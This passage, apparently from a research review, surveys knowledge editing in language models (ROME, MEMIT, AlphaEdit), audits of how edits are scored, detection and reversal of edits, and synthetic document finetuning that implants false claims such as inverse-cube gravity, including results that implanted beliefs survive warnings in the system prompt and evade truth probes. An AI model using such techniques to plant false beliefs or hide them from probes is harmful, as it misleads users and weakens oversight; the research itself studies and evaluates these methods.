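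They then used ROME to give single entities a new neighbour. The distance of an edit is the number of steps between the old neighbour and the new one. No such edit can be consistent by itself, because the new neighbour ends up with two entities on the same side, so we can't say what the rest of that ring should look like afterwards. But the edit doesn't involve the other two rings, which should stay exactly as they were.

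An edit of distance 1 lowered recall in an unrelated ring by 1.8 percentage points on average, and an edit of distance 2 lowered it by 67 points. Even edits that corrected one of the model's mistakes lowered it by about 22 points.

To measure what had happened inside the model, Nishi and colleagues recorded the distance between every pair of entities' activations before and after the edit. If $D_\varnothing$ is the table of distances before and $D_*$ the table after, the distortion is

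$$R = \frac{\lVert D_* - D_\varnothing \rVert}{\lVert D_\varnothing \rVert},$$

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Take three entities at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, with distances of 1, 1 and 2. If an edit makes the first two swap places, R is $\sqrt{2/6}$, or about 0.58, although the overall shape is the same. If an edit doubles every distance, R is 1, although the entities keep their order. R therefore registers any change in the distances, and the evidence that the ring itself has broken up comes from the pictures.

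Across edited models, R accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. Nishi and colleagues call the effect representation shattering and propose it as the reason why editing damages models. They found the same broad pattern with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, another locate-then-edit method. These are the results for an unrelated ring that the editing method had not used in any way:

| Method | Recall lost, distance 2 (points) | Recall lost, distance 4 (points) | Distortion, distance 2 | Distortion, distance 4 |
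|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 67.0 | 77.9 | 21.9 | 28.7 |
| MEMIT | 51.9 | 70.3 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 47.5 | 66.1 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| PMET | 43.4 | 52.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 |

The newer methods distort the activations less and do less damage. But between distances 2 and 4, MEMIT's distortion hardly rises while the loss of recall grows by 18 points, so distortion can't fully explain the loss.

It is also unclear whether the damaged geometry causes the wrong answers. Nishi and colleagues argue that choosing a more distant edit comes close to intervening on the geometry directly, though they don't claim a proof. But a more distant edit may also need a larger change to the weights, which could damage the geometry and the answers independently. They also measured the activations near the end of a two-layer network, where scrambled activations would almost certainly affect the answers. It would be more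 convincing to repair the geometry of an edited model and see whether its accuracy returns.

### From toy worlds to pretrained models

A toy world helps rule out other explanations for a failed edit. When a pretrained model doesn't update the facts that follow from an edit, it may never have known the connecting fact, or the benchmark's answer may be wrong. Neither explains why recall collapsed in the ring world for rings that the edit didn't concern. One such clear failure is enough to refute the idea that ROME's changes stay local by design.

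We can't infer from this experiment how large the effect is elsewhere. Nishi and colleagues suggest that we shouldn't readily trust an editing method at scale if it fails in such a simple setting. But their setting is harder than a real one in one respect, because the model has only 24 dimensions to represent 2,048 entities, compared with 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3 8B. Its facts therefore have to share space to an extreme degree, and AlphaEdit, which looks for directions that other facts hardly use, presumably finds very few. Real facts also have meanings and overlapping connections, which three random rings lack.

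For these reasons, the checks on pretrained models are important. The months of the year form a ring in the activations of Llama 3 8B. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to teach the model wrong answers to prompts such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of". They made 36 such edits, in batches of four, with answers one, two or three months too early. The further off the answers were, the more the ring broke up and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning test. The ring also broke up in Mamba 2.8B, which has a different architecture. However, making 36 edits that contradict the calendar is a severe intervention, so we can infer little from these results about the effect of one ordinary correction.

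Their test with cities is closer to ordinary editing. They took the five largest cities in each of five European countries and used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it placed each city in a different country, either the nearest or the farthest in the model's activations. Paris, for example, lay closer to Spain than to the United Kingdom. On average, moving a city to the farthest country caused about 15% more distortion than moving it to the nearest. Distortion from ROME also rose with distance in the ring world, but there it was about twelve times as high at distance 2 as at distance 1. The activations for cities and countries formed no clear tree, so it is harder to say what structure the edits broke.

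### Predicting what an edit will disturb

If edits spread through shared space in the model, it should be possible to predict where they will go before making them. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, compare the gradients of two facts. A fact's gradient shows how each weight would have to change to make the model's answer more probable. If $p_x$ and $p_y$ are the probabilities of the answers to two questions, a small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient of $p_x$ changes $p_y$ by roughly

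$$\eta\,\nabla p_x \cdot \nabla p_y = \eta\,\lVert\nabla p_x\rVert\,\lVert\nabla p_y\rVert\cos\phi,$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients. Their measure, GradSim, is $\cos\phi$. When it is high, a change to one fact should carry over to the other.

On RippleEdits, with ROME and MEMIT, GradSim's correlation with how well an edit spread to the facts that should change was as high as 0.85. The points fell into two clusters, one of successes and one of failures, so some of that correlation may reflect the gap between the clusters rather than a steady relationship. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same, so GradSim predicts useful spread better than damage. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a related measure of how facts move together in the weights. For most editing methods, their measure was associated with better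 spread to related facts, and its link with damage to other facts was weaker.

A high GradSim score does not guarantee a correct result. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients of the plain and negated sentences are very similar, so the edit affects both in the same way, although logic requires opposite effects. Models also answered "Syria" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks, and the gradient for "Syria" was much closer to that of the edit than the gradient for "Arabic" was. Edits made in one language mostly failed to carry over to another, and in those cases GradSim was close to zero. The negation failure involves high similarity, although Qin and colleagues describe all these failures as cases of low similarity.

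*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* predicts damage with a measure that needs about 16 kilobytes per fact for Llama 3 8B, compared with about 32 gigabytes for a full gradient. It takes the activation at the last token of each subject, at one layer about a third of the way through the model, and computes the cosine similarity between two subjects' activations. This fits the way ROME works, because subjects with similar activations at that layer will tend to have similar keys.

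The test used 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and another fact, with three models and five editing methods. The new measure's rank correlation with the size of the side effect was between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. These correlations may be somewhat high because the researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of side effects, which tends to raise a correlation. For AlphaEdit on Llama 3, the paper reports a correlation of 0.88 in the main results and 0.65 in the comparison of layers, although these appear to be the same quantity.

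Side effects were negligible below a similarity of about 0.7 and rose sharply but unevenly above it. In GPT-2 XL, an edit that made London the capital of Denmark barely affected Stockholm as the capital of Sweden, despite a similarity of 0.88. The paper lists this among several cases with minimal side effects, but some of the others had larger ones. After an edit to the official language of Italy, the log-probability of Dutch as the language of the Dutch Republic changed by 2.12, which means the probability changed by a factor of about eight if the logarithm is natural.

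Many of the facts at risk have no obvious connection with the edit. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts in a collection of 11,427. In one cluster of 1,149 closely linked facts, 88% of the links joined facts about different subjects. Tests that follow a knowledge graph for two steps would miss most such connections. A developer could use the similarity measure to choose which facts to check after an edit or protect during it, but the paper does not test whether it helps with protection. The measure also does not distinguish between changes that should follow from an edit and changes that should not, so deciding which are errors still requires a knowledge graph or some other account of the facts.

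## Did the edited model learn the fact? Audits of editing

In most of the experiments described so far, an edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer to a direct question, and the researchers then look at what else changed. Three audits published in 2025 and 2026 made this first test harder, and scores that had been close to 100% fell sharply.

### When the test supplies the answer

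Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether editing can correct a model's own mistakes. Their benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions, such as whom Grete Stern married, taken from three established question-answering datasets. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered wrongly, edited in the right answer and asked again. They compared ROME, MEMIT, MEND, GRACE, WISE and a form of fine-tuning. GRACE and WISE store edits in added components.

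Under the scoring that most editing papers use, these methods averaged about 96%. When the edited Llama 2 7B had to answer the questions in the ordinary way, the average was 38.5%, with scores of 61.1% for fine-tuning, 58.5% for ROME, 55.2% for MEMIT, 33.3% for MEND, 21.6% for WISE and 1.2% for GRACE.

Yang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to two features of the usual scoring. One is teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer word by word and checks only whether it predicts each next word. For example, suppose the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, and each name in the answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" is one token. An edited model that would begin its own answer with "Albert" gets the first token wrong, but the tester replaces it with "Wilhelm" before asking for the next one. The model may well then predict "Conrad" and "Röntgen" correctly.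 It would score two out of three, even though it would have answered wrongly on its own.

The tester also cuts the output to the length of the correct answer. One edited model answered the Nobel question with Röntgen's full name and then kept repeating it, but the cut removed the repetition and left a perfect answer.

Experiments on 3,000 of the questions with Llama 3 8B show what happens when such aids are removed one at a time. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the scores are in per cent:

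| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Short instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Model continues from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Whole answer must be right | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

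The last row mixes two kinds of failure. GPT-4o mini judged the answers, and its instructions told it to reject a correct answer if the model repeated it, so a model could fail for naming Röntgen five times even though he was the right person. In other cases, the extra text introduced an error. One model gave the right date for April Fools' Day, April 1st, and then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". The row above is probably a better guide to whether the model learned the fact, and there ROME still scores 78.3%. GRACE failed much earlier. Just putting "Please answer the question" before the question more than halved its score.

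### The answer after "is not"

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the word "not" changes an edited model's answers. The researchers applied nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. In their example, the model gives French as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, and the edit changes this to English. The edited model then completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it also writes "English" after "is not".

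They also tried the opposite edit, which states that her mother tongue is not English. Together with the two ways of asking, this gives four combinations. The table shows how often Llama 3 produced the edited word ("English" in the example) after editing with AlphaEdit, in per cent:

| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" (should be high) | Edit "is", ask "is not" (should be low) | Edit "is not", ask "is not" (should be high) | Edit "is not", ask "is" (should be low) |
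|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 96.0 | 83.0 |
| zsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 93.6 | 86.8 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 89.8 | 73.2 |
| WikiCounterfact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 64.2 | 36.2 |

On CounterFact and zsRE, a mismatch between edit and question lowered the score by only 7 to 23 points. WikiCounterfact is an exception to Liu and colleagues' claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. On that dataset, Llama 3 produced the edited word after "is not" in at most 8.2% of cases, whichever method was used. Even so, AlphaEdit left the new answer more probable than the old one after "is not" in 78.2% of cases.

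Their explanation is that editing finds shortcuts, much as adversarial attacks do. An adversarial attack can make an image classifier label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon by changing the pixels slightly, even though the photograph still looks like a panda. An editing method also searches for a small change that produces a chosen output. Its objective specifies when the model should output "English" but includes no examples of when it shouldn't. The easiest solution may be a direct link from the name "Darrieux" to the word "English", regardless of how the two are related in the sentence.

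The design of these methods makes such a link likely. The model retrieves the new value at the last token of "Darrieux", before it reaches "not", so the value is the same in both sentences. Later layers could still account for "not", but the editing objective doesn't require it.

To interpret the "is not" results, we need to know how unedited models complete the same prompts, which the paper doesn't report. People seldom deny something that nobody would have expected, so a sentence beginning "Her mother tongue is not" may often continue with the language a reader would have guessed. If the unedited Llama 3 writes "French" there 70% of the time, then AlphaEdit has made "English" behave like any other fact the model holds, and the problem is how the model handles negation. One reason to suspect this is that the small model Hase and colleagues trained on a known corpus failed its negation tests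 before any edit. Running the same prompts on the unedited models would take little compute and would show whether this explanation is right.

The opposite edit avoids part of this problem. CounterFact uses new answers that the model initially considers unlikely. Yet after edits stating that the answer was not, for example, "English", the model gave the denied answer to the plain question 83% of the time. Trouble with negated questions can't explain this, because the plain question contains no "not". The editing method had optimised the model to produce the word "English" after one sentence about Darrieux, and the model then produced it after a different sentence about her.

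Another of their tests avoids negation. They joined each question and its new answer into a statement and asked the model to act as a strict fact-checker and reply "True" or "False". They left out statements that the model had accepted both before and after the edit. With AlphaEdit, Llama 3 accepted 76.5% of the statements from CounterFact, 70.9% from zsRE, 65.8% from WikiCounterfact and 33.5% from MQuAKE. Qwen2.5 accepted far fewer, between 16.8% and 47.3% depending on the dataset. On WikiCounterfact, Llama 3 accepted the new facts about as often as it produced them. In most other cases the models accepted the new facts less often than they produced them, which is better evidence than the results on negated sentences that many edits fail to carry over to a different kind of question.

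### Choosing between the old answer and the new

In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave edited models multiple-choice questions that listed both the old and new answers. They call it surface compliance when a model writes the new answer in free text but doesn't choose it in the multiple-choice question. In their example, an edited model writes that Superman belongs to the DC Universe, but chooses its original answer, "New Gods", when it has to pick between the two. One version of the test adds the option of being uncertain.

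They edited 1,000 zsRE facts into Llama 3 8B with three methods. Besides AlphaEdit, they used RLEdit, which trains a second network to produce the weight changes, and UltraEdit, which needs no such training and which some of the same researchers had developed. The scores are in per cent:

| Method | Writes the new answer | Chooses the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 |
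| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 |

RLEdit and UltraEdit clearly show surface compliance. AlphaEdit doesn't, at least on average, because the model it edited chose the new answer about as often as it wrote it. Small differences in the last column mean little. When Gu and colleagues varied the wording and order of the options, the unedited model chose the new answer in about 40% of cases with two options and about 50% with three.

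They also put short passages into the prompt. A passage supporting the old answer reduced AlphaEdit's share from 79.4% to 5.9%, which they take as a sign that edited facts are fragile. But a passage supporting the new answer also raised the unedited model's share from 33.7% to 88.5%. Whether a passage in the prompt changes the answer therefore doesn't distinguish edited facts from other facts very well.

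To find out whether an edit can be replaced, Gu and colleagues edited the same 1,000 facts three times, to the correct answer, then to a false one, then back to the correct one. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the latest answer in 79.4% of cases after the first round, 56.6% after the second and 56.8% after the third. With RLEdit, the shares were 41.9%, 8.4% and 27.8%. They conclude that conflicting edits leave residues in the weights, which keep the model from returning to the state it was in after the first round.

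AlphaEdit has a term that protects earlier edits, so another possible reason is that in the third round it was protecting the false answers from the second. Each model had also received 3,000 edits by then, which might have degraded it regardless of their content. A control with unrelated facts in the second round would help separate these explanations.

### Thousands of edits in a row

Scores fell most when Yang and colleagues edited the same model 1,000 times, one question after another. The six methods averaged 9.3% on QAEdit. Fine-tuning scored 40.5%, but the other five averaged about 3%, and ROME and MEMIT never exceeded 0.2%. To see how the losses build up, the researchers used MEMIT to edit Llama 3 with five batches of 20 questions. The first batch of edits worked well initially, but the model lost more of them with each later batch, and the later batches were less successful from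 the start.

Fine-tuning did better here than its reputation suggests, partly because Yang and colleagues trained the model on each word of the answer in turn, as ordinary fine-tuning does. The older, capped version in the ROME comparison used only the prediction at the last token to raise the probability of every word in the answer. After 1,000 edits, though, Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned models kept only between 0.4% and 20.4% of their answers to unrelated questions. GRACE preserved all the unrelated answers but learned only about 2% of the new ones.

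Newer methods work over much longer runs of edits. In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, Liu and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, one at a time. AlphaEdit's efficacy fell to zero on its own but reached 77.8% when they added their own method's protection. They counted an edit only if the new answer was the model's top prediction, which is stricter than CounterFact's original test of comparing two probabilities. This is good evidence against the claim that long runs of edits must destroy a model. However, the main experiments include no negated, true/false or multiple-choice questions, so the surviving edits could still be mere links between a name and a word.

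### The same edits in conversation

Scores fell when Yang and colleagues made the test more realistic, but scores on one kind of question rose when Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. Most tests of multi-step reasoning require the model to complete an unfinished sentence with the final answer in the next few words. Chatbots usually work through such questions in steps, so Ye and colleagues posed the questions as ordinary chat messages and let the edited models reply at length. A language model graded how well each reply agreed with the edited fact, and the researchers converted the grades to a 0–100 scale.

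Qwen3.5 9B scored 6.4 before editing, 65.8 after editing with ROME and 60.8 with MEMIT. Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.4 before editing, 55.0 with ROME and 52.0 with MEMIT. Replies tended to be either fully right or fully wrong. With ROME on Qwen3.5, 56.7% of replies received the top grade and 24.2% the lowest.

This result is considerably better than those from RippleEdits and MQuAKE, where models rarely used a ROME edit as a premise. In 81.3% of the correct replies, the edited Qwen3.5 worked through the first step and then the second. Once a model has written down the edited fact, it can reason from it as it would from a fact in the prompt, which models could already do fairly well. A model that does this comes closer to believing the fact. The test also meets Yang and colleagues' main requirements, because the model writes its own reply and decides when to stop.

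This does not answer the objection that edited models learn shortcuts, and some of Ye and colleagues' other results support that objection. When they asked about a different property of the edited subject, models edited with MEMIT preferred the edited answer to the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases. When they asked about the same property of a different subject, the rate was only 18% to 21%, so the edit was tied much more to the subject's name than to the relation.

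They disagree, though, about whether this is inevitable. An edit specifies the model's output after one sentence, and countless settings of the weights would produce that output while giving different answers elsewhere. Minor details of the search can affect which of these settings the method finds. For example, most locate-then-edit methods inherited ROME's step size of 0.5, which produces values far outside the model's normal range. With a step size of 0.01, MEMIT was less prone to giving the edited answer where it didn't belong than MEMIT-LTI, a variant designed to prevent that error. In the negation audit, MEMIT-LTI did little better than the other eight methods. If a smaller step size also reduced the errors after "is not", shortcuts would look more like a tuning problem than a flaw in the whole approach.

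### Measuring what else changed

Tests of whether an edit leaves unrelated facts alone also have problems. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 of the unrelated questions in zsRE. Only about 33% of the dataset's answers agreed with Llama 3's answers before any edit, so for the rest there was no correct answer to preserve. Even where they agreed, Llama 3 matched the exact wording only 0.5% of the time. Teacher forcing distorts the scores here too. On questions where the model's answer differed from the dataset's, it still got 37.6% of the answer tokens right, because being given "Massachusetts" makes "Institute of Technology" likely whatever the question is.

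They propose comparing the model with its former self. Let $S_k(q)$ be the $k$ tokens that the original model considers most likely after question $q$, and $S_k^*(q)$ the same for the edited model. The preserved share is

$$\frac{|S_k(q) \cap S_k^*(q)|}{k}.$$

If four of the five most likely tokens are still among the top five after the edit, the score for $k=5$ is 80%.

To compare the two kinds of score, the researchers varied the constant in MEMIT that sets how much old facts count, by a factor of 10,000. On CounterFact, the usual score for neighbouring subjects varied only between 87.1% and 89.7%, while the new measure, the share of questions whose top token was the same after editing, ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%. After 2,000 zsRE edits, the top token was unchanged for 46.0% of unrelated questions with MEMIT and 32.6% with AlphaEdit, yet the usual token score put AlphaEdit slightly ahead.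 Both methods also scored higher than the unedited model on the usual score, so it can hardly measure what the model has kept.

The new measure probably overstates the loss of facts, because it uses only the first token of the answer. After the AlphaEdit edits, exact matches with the dataset's wording rose from 0.2% to 6.8%, which suggests that the model had learned the dataset's terse style. If a model used to begin its answer with "The actor was" and now begins with the actor's name, the measure would count the answer as changed, although the model still names the right actor.

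### Detecting and undoing edits

Someone could distribute a model edited to spread misinformation, so it would be useful to find and remove edits without the original model. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe detectors that can recognise an edited fact from the edited model alone. One method infers the edited relation and its new object from the weights.

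Removal relies on the fact that any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where $\sigma_i$ gives the size of each piece. Earlier research found that locate-then-edit changes are concentrated in the largest pieces, and that deleting these moves the model's answers back towards the original ones. This suggests that such edits cover up the old fact without erasing it.

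Deleting whole pieces also removes edits that are worth keeping. After the largest pieces were deleted from a GPT-2 XL model edited with ROME, it agreed with the edited model on only 21% of the edits that should have stayed. Jiang and colleagues instead multiply each entry of $u_i$ and $v_i$ by an adjustable number between 0 and 1. They train these numbers until the answers about the selected facts resemble those of the model without its largest pieces, and they penalise changes at any token except the last one in the subject's name. Agreement on the edits to keep rose to 74%, though a simpler baseline that edited the selected facts a second time reached 85%. Jiang and colleagues expect this method to separate edits only if there are not too many. It also needs a list of the facts to reverse, so any edit the detectors miss stays in the model.

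## Teaching a claim through documents: synthetic document finetuning

A one-triple edit doesn't specify what else should change, and edited models mostly fail to infer it. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) gives the model much more information about the new claim. A second language model writes thousands of documents that take the claim for granted, and the model under study trains on them much as it trained on its original text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared SDF with prompting and with AlphaEdit on 24 claims, nearly all of which contain far more than one triple can express.

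### A world described in prose

SDF starts from a universe context, several paragraphs that describe a world in which the claim is true. One example is the claim that Kansas voters approved an amendment in August 2022 removing abortion rights protections from the state constitution. In fact, they rejected it. In the universe context, the amendment passes 52% to 48% because of high turnout in conservative rural counties, and a six-week abortion ban takes effect immediately.

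These paragraphs specify which consequences of a claim hold, as the rules of a knowledge graph do for a triple. If gravity followed an inverse-cube law, for example, the length of the year might change, or some other mechanism might preserve it. The writer of the universe context chooses one outcome, which leaves much less unspecified than a one-sentence edit does. Prose can also state consequences specific to one case, such as the ban in Kansas, which no general rule would yield. However, an automated reasoner can't check the paragraphs for contradictions or derive the consequences they leave out.

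A language model uses the universe context to list kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks. It then generates ideas for specific documents of each kind, writes them, and revises them once. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents per claim, about 20 million tokens in all, for roughly $80. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result with LoRA, usually one claim at a time.

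The web texts are included because a model trained only on the synthetic documents brings up the claim where it doesn't belong. For example, a model trained on a false account of how Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, was approved might mention the drug when asked how the American regulator assesses drugs for rare diseases. Starting each synthetic document with a fixed marker also helps. Training teaches the model to predict the text after the marker but not the marker itself, so the model learns to raise the subject after the marker rather than everywhere. Even so, the trained models mentioned their subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

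### Belief depth, tested on a cake

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. Its three parts are generality, robustness and internal representation. One claim they implanted is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C) instead of the usual 350°F (177°C).

Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't ask about it. For instance, Slocum and colleagues ask the model to write code for a smart oven or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They explain that the budget depends on how long ovens last at their operating temperature. Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, then judges which temperature the reply fits.

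In one robustness test, Claude 4 Sonnet argues against the claim over four turns of conversation, pointing out contradictions. In another, the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation) tells the model that it was just finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense.

To test whether the model internally represents the implanted claim as true, the researchers train a linear probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects. They then apply the probe to a question about baking temperature, once with the answer 450°F and once with 350°F. The implanted claim passes if the probe classifies the first as true and the second as false.

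In the practical tasks and the estimates, the judge discards replies that don't clearly fit either version of the claim, so the generality scores show which version the model uses when it uses one, not how often the claim affects its work. If 5 replies in 100 used 450°F, one used 350°F and the rest mentioned no temperature, the score would be 83%. Questions about direct consequences, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries, are scored more strictly, because a reply with no sign of the false version normally counts as agreeing with the truth.

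### Three methods, four kinds of claim

Slocum and colleagues sorted the claims by how plausible a model would find them beforehand:

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
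| After the cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days |

For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and the best was kept. Prompted and SDF models used the implanted claims widely in related tasks, though much less when the claims were egregious. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to use them. One subtle claim credits a fictional Dr Elena Marconi with discovering that traders unconsciously favour prices in Fibonacci ratios. When asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, the prompted and SDF models cited her research, while the model edited with AlphaEdit gave general arguments for each side.

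The prompted models did much worse when challenged. When the system prompt said that the model had been finetuned on something false, both the prompted model and the model edited with AlphaEdit answered that Kansas voters had rejected the amendment. The SDF model still said that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. In debates, SDF models often argued back with details from the universe context. In RippleEdits, stating the new fact in the prompt clearly beat changing the weights, but a prompted model can reason well from a claim and still drop it when asked what it really believes.

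More reasoning didn't help the models recognize that the claims were false. Qwen3 32B, trained on six of the claims, believed them about as firmly with 1,200 tokens of reasoning as with none, and it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one reply, it mentioned the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still chose 450°F. Across several model families with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed the claims at least as firmly as smaller ones. All of these models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, and Slocum and colleagues warn that future training may teach models to question their own beliefs.

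Claims dated after the training cutoff are the weakest evidence for SDF, since the original model's training data contained nothing against them and the model often already treated them as plausible. Across all 24 claims, the probability the original model assigned to the false option in a multiple-choice question accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in most measures of success. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were much less predictive.

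### Cutting a story into triples

AlphaEdit needs each edit as a subject, an old object and a new object, so Slocum and colleagues turned every clause of the universe context into a one-sentence claim and had Claude rewrite it in that form. The baking temperature fits this form easily. But "the amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, and adding the year, state and topic makes the subject long. AlphaEdit uses the activation at the subject's last token as the key. This activation also carries information about the preceding words, so the edit ties the new value to any long lead-in as well as to the subject. They tried several phrasings and then many rewrites of each claim, but the additional rewrites brought no consistent gain.

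This is a fair test of whether AlphaEdit can teach a model a whole story, but a less fair test of editing by triples, because the conversion loses the connections between clauses, such as that the rural turnout explains the narrow win. Many of the edits also concern the same subject, which causes the conflict that spoiled some of ChainEdit's results with MEMIT. In the description of the method, AlphaEdit changes the first matrix of a single MLP, whereas ROME and its successors change the second, though this may only be a slip in the write-up. A closer comparison would use claims that fit in one triple, derive their consequences from a graph's rules, and give both methods the same list.

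Still, AlphaEdit's failure here fits the audits' finding that many edits don't carry over to a different kind of question.

### Why documents beat paraphrases

Teaching a claim well depends on the variety of the documents as well as the list of consequences. Slocum and colleagues tested whether 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context teach a claim as well as 40,000 different documents. They kept the number of texts fixed and varied how many different prompts generated them. Paraphrases did about as well on direct questions, but varied documents did much better on practical tasks and indirect consequences.

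This limits the comparison with a graph's rules. Rules can supply the right consequences, but a model that repeatedly reads those consequences in the same form seems to learn to state them rather than use them. The model may also be recalling part of what looks like inference, since some of the 40,000 documents about hot ovens probably discuss bakery safety or equipment costs directly. ChainEdit had a similar problem when its follow-up edits supplied the answers to the test.

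Revising poor documents to match the universe context more closely and state its content more directly also greatly strengthened belief, while making them more realistic had little effect. If a graph stored the intended facts, a program could check each document against them before training. Researchers have already used a graph of entities to generate varied training text, but they did so to teach a model the content of a small set of documents, not to replace a fact.

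Slocum and colleagues found that the apparent reliability of the documents made little difference. Crediting the claims to famous institutions didn't strengthen belief, and removing every name didn't weaken it. A notice at the top of each document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, weakened belief only in egregious claims. Training on conversations in which a system prompt told the model to pretend that the claim was true did not make the model believe it. The model learned to pretend, but answered truthfully again once they removed the prompt.

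### Claims that stay fragile

The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used the law to solve physics problems and to estimate the chance of finding planets around other stars. But it could also identify the law as the error when researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was false. By this report's working definition of belief, it only partly believed the claim. Egregious claims also scored poorly when the model saw the true and false universe contexts side by side and had to choose the likelier one.

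When a simulated web search returned the true universe context, SDF models often gave up the implanted claim. But for most kinds of claim, a search result supporting the false version moved the original model by a similar amount. The comparison shows how strongly models follow what they have just read, not that implanted claims are especially weak.

The standard probes classified most claims as true after either prompting or SDF, again except for the most egregious, so they couldn't detect the difference seen in the debates. For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. Without the implanted true claims, the probe could have succeeded just by recognising what the model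 had learned from synthetic text.

This probe correctly classified the subtle and egregious claims as false, but it classified all the claims dated after the cutoff as true, along with three of the five from before it. Slocum and colleagues conclude that no direction in the activations separates these claims from real knowledge, although the failure of one trained probe can't quite establish that.

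A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. Breaking the probe down into interpretable features showed that some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to whatever is normal and unsurprising. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than web text did, so the probe may partly have detected how the documents presented the claims.

### Neighbouring claims

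A smaller probe experiment tested how SDF affects claims related to the implanted one. It used three egregious claims, including the one about cakes, and Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights. For each claim, it tested 20 statements that would be more likely if the claim were true but did not restate it. For example, if astronomers discovered a dwarf planet in 2024, schools have probably updated their science curricula.

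In the smaller model, the probe's average probability rose by 0.53 for the cake claim and by 0.27 for related statements. In the larger model, it rose by 0.38 for the claim but fell by 0.02 for related statements. Only one of the three claims, that the results of arithmetic depend on where you are, clearly spread to related statements in the larger model. Finetuning also changed the smaller model's assessment of unrelated statements but had little effect on the larger model's, which fits the familiar trade-off between ripple effects and specificity.

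Training on false claims also brought the probe's scores for plain truths and plain falsehoods closer together. Training on two sets of neutral conversations didn't have this effect, but training on mathematical reasoning did, so falsehood may not be the only cause. These results come from few statements and small models. They give a reason to test neighbouring claims after SDF, but they don't show how far its effects spread.

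### One model for any claim in the prompt

SDF needs a new set of documents and a new training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that believes whatever claim appears in a labelled field of its system prompt. They wrote about 10,000 false claims, generated documents for each, and trained the model on these documents, with each document placed after its claim. They then tested the model with new claims in the field. In one test, the claim was that New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas, and they asked the model for the elevation of Canada's capital.

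Their belief rate counts only replies that act on the claim and never cite the prompt as the claim's source, even in the model's reasoning. On simple questions about new claims, the rate rose from 9% for the original Qwen3 8B to 86% after training on 10,000 claims. The method worked less well on a mixture of RippleEdits facts and false statements from a fact-checking dataset, where the rate was about 16% after training on 100 claims and 60% after 4,000.

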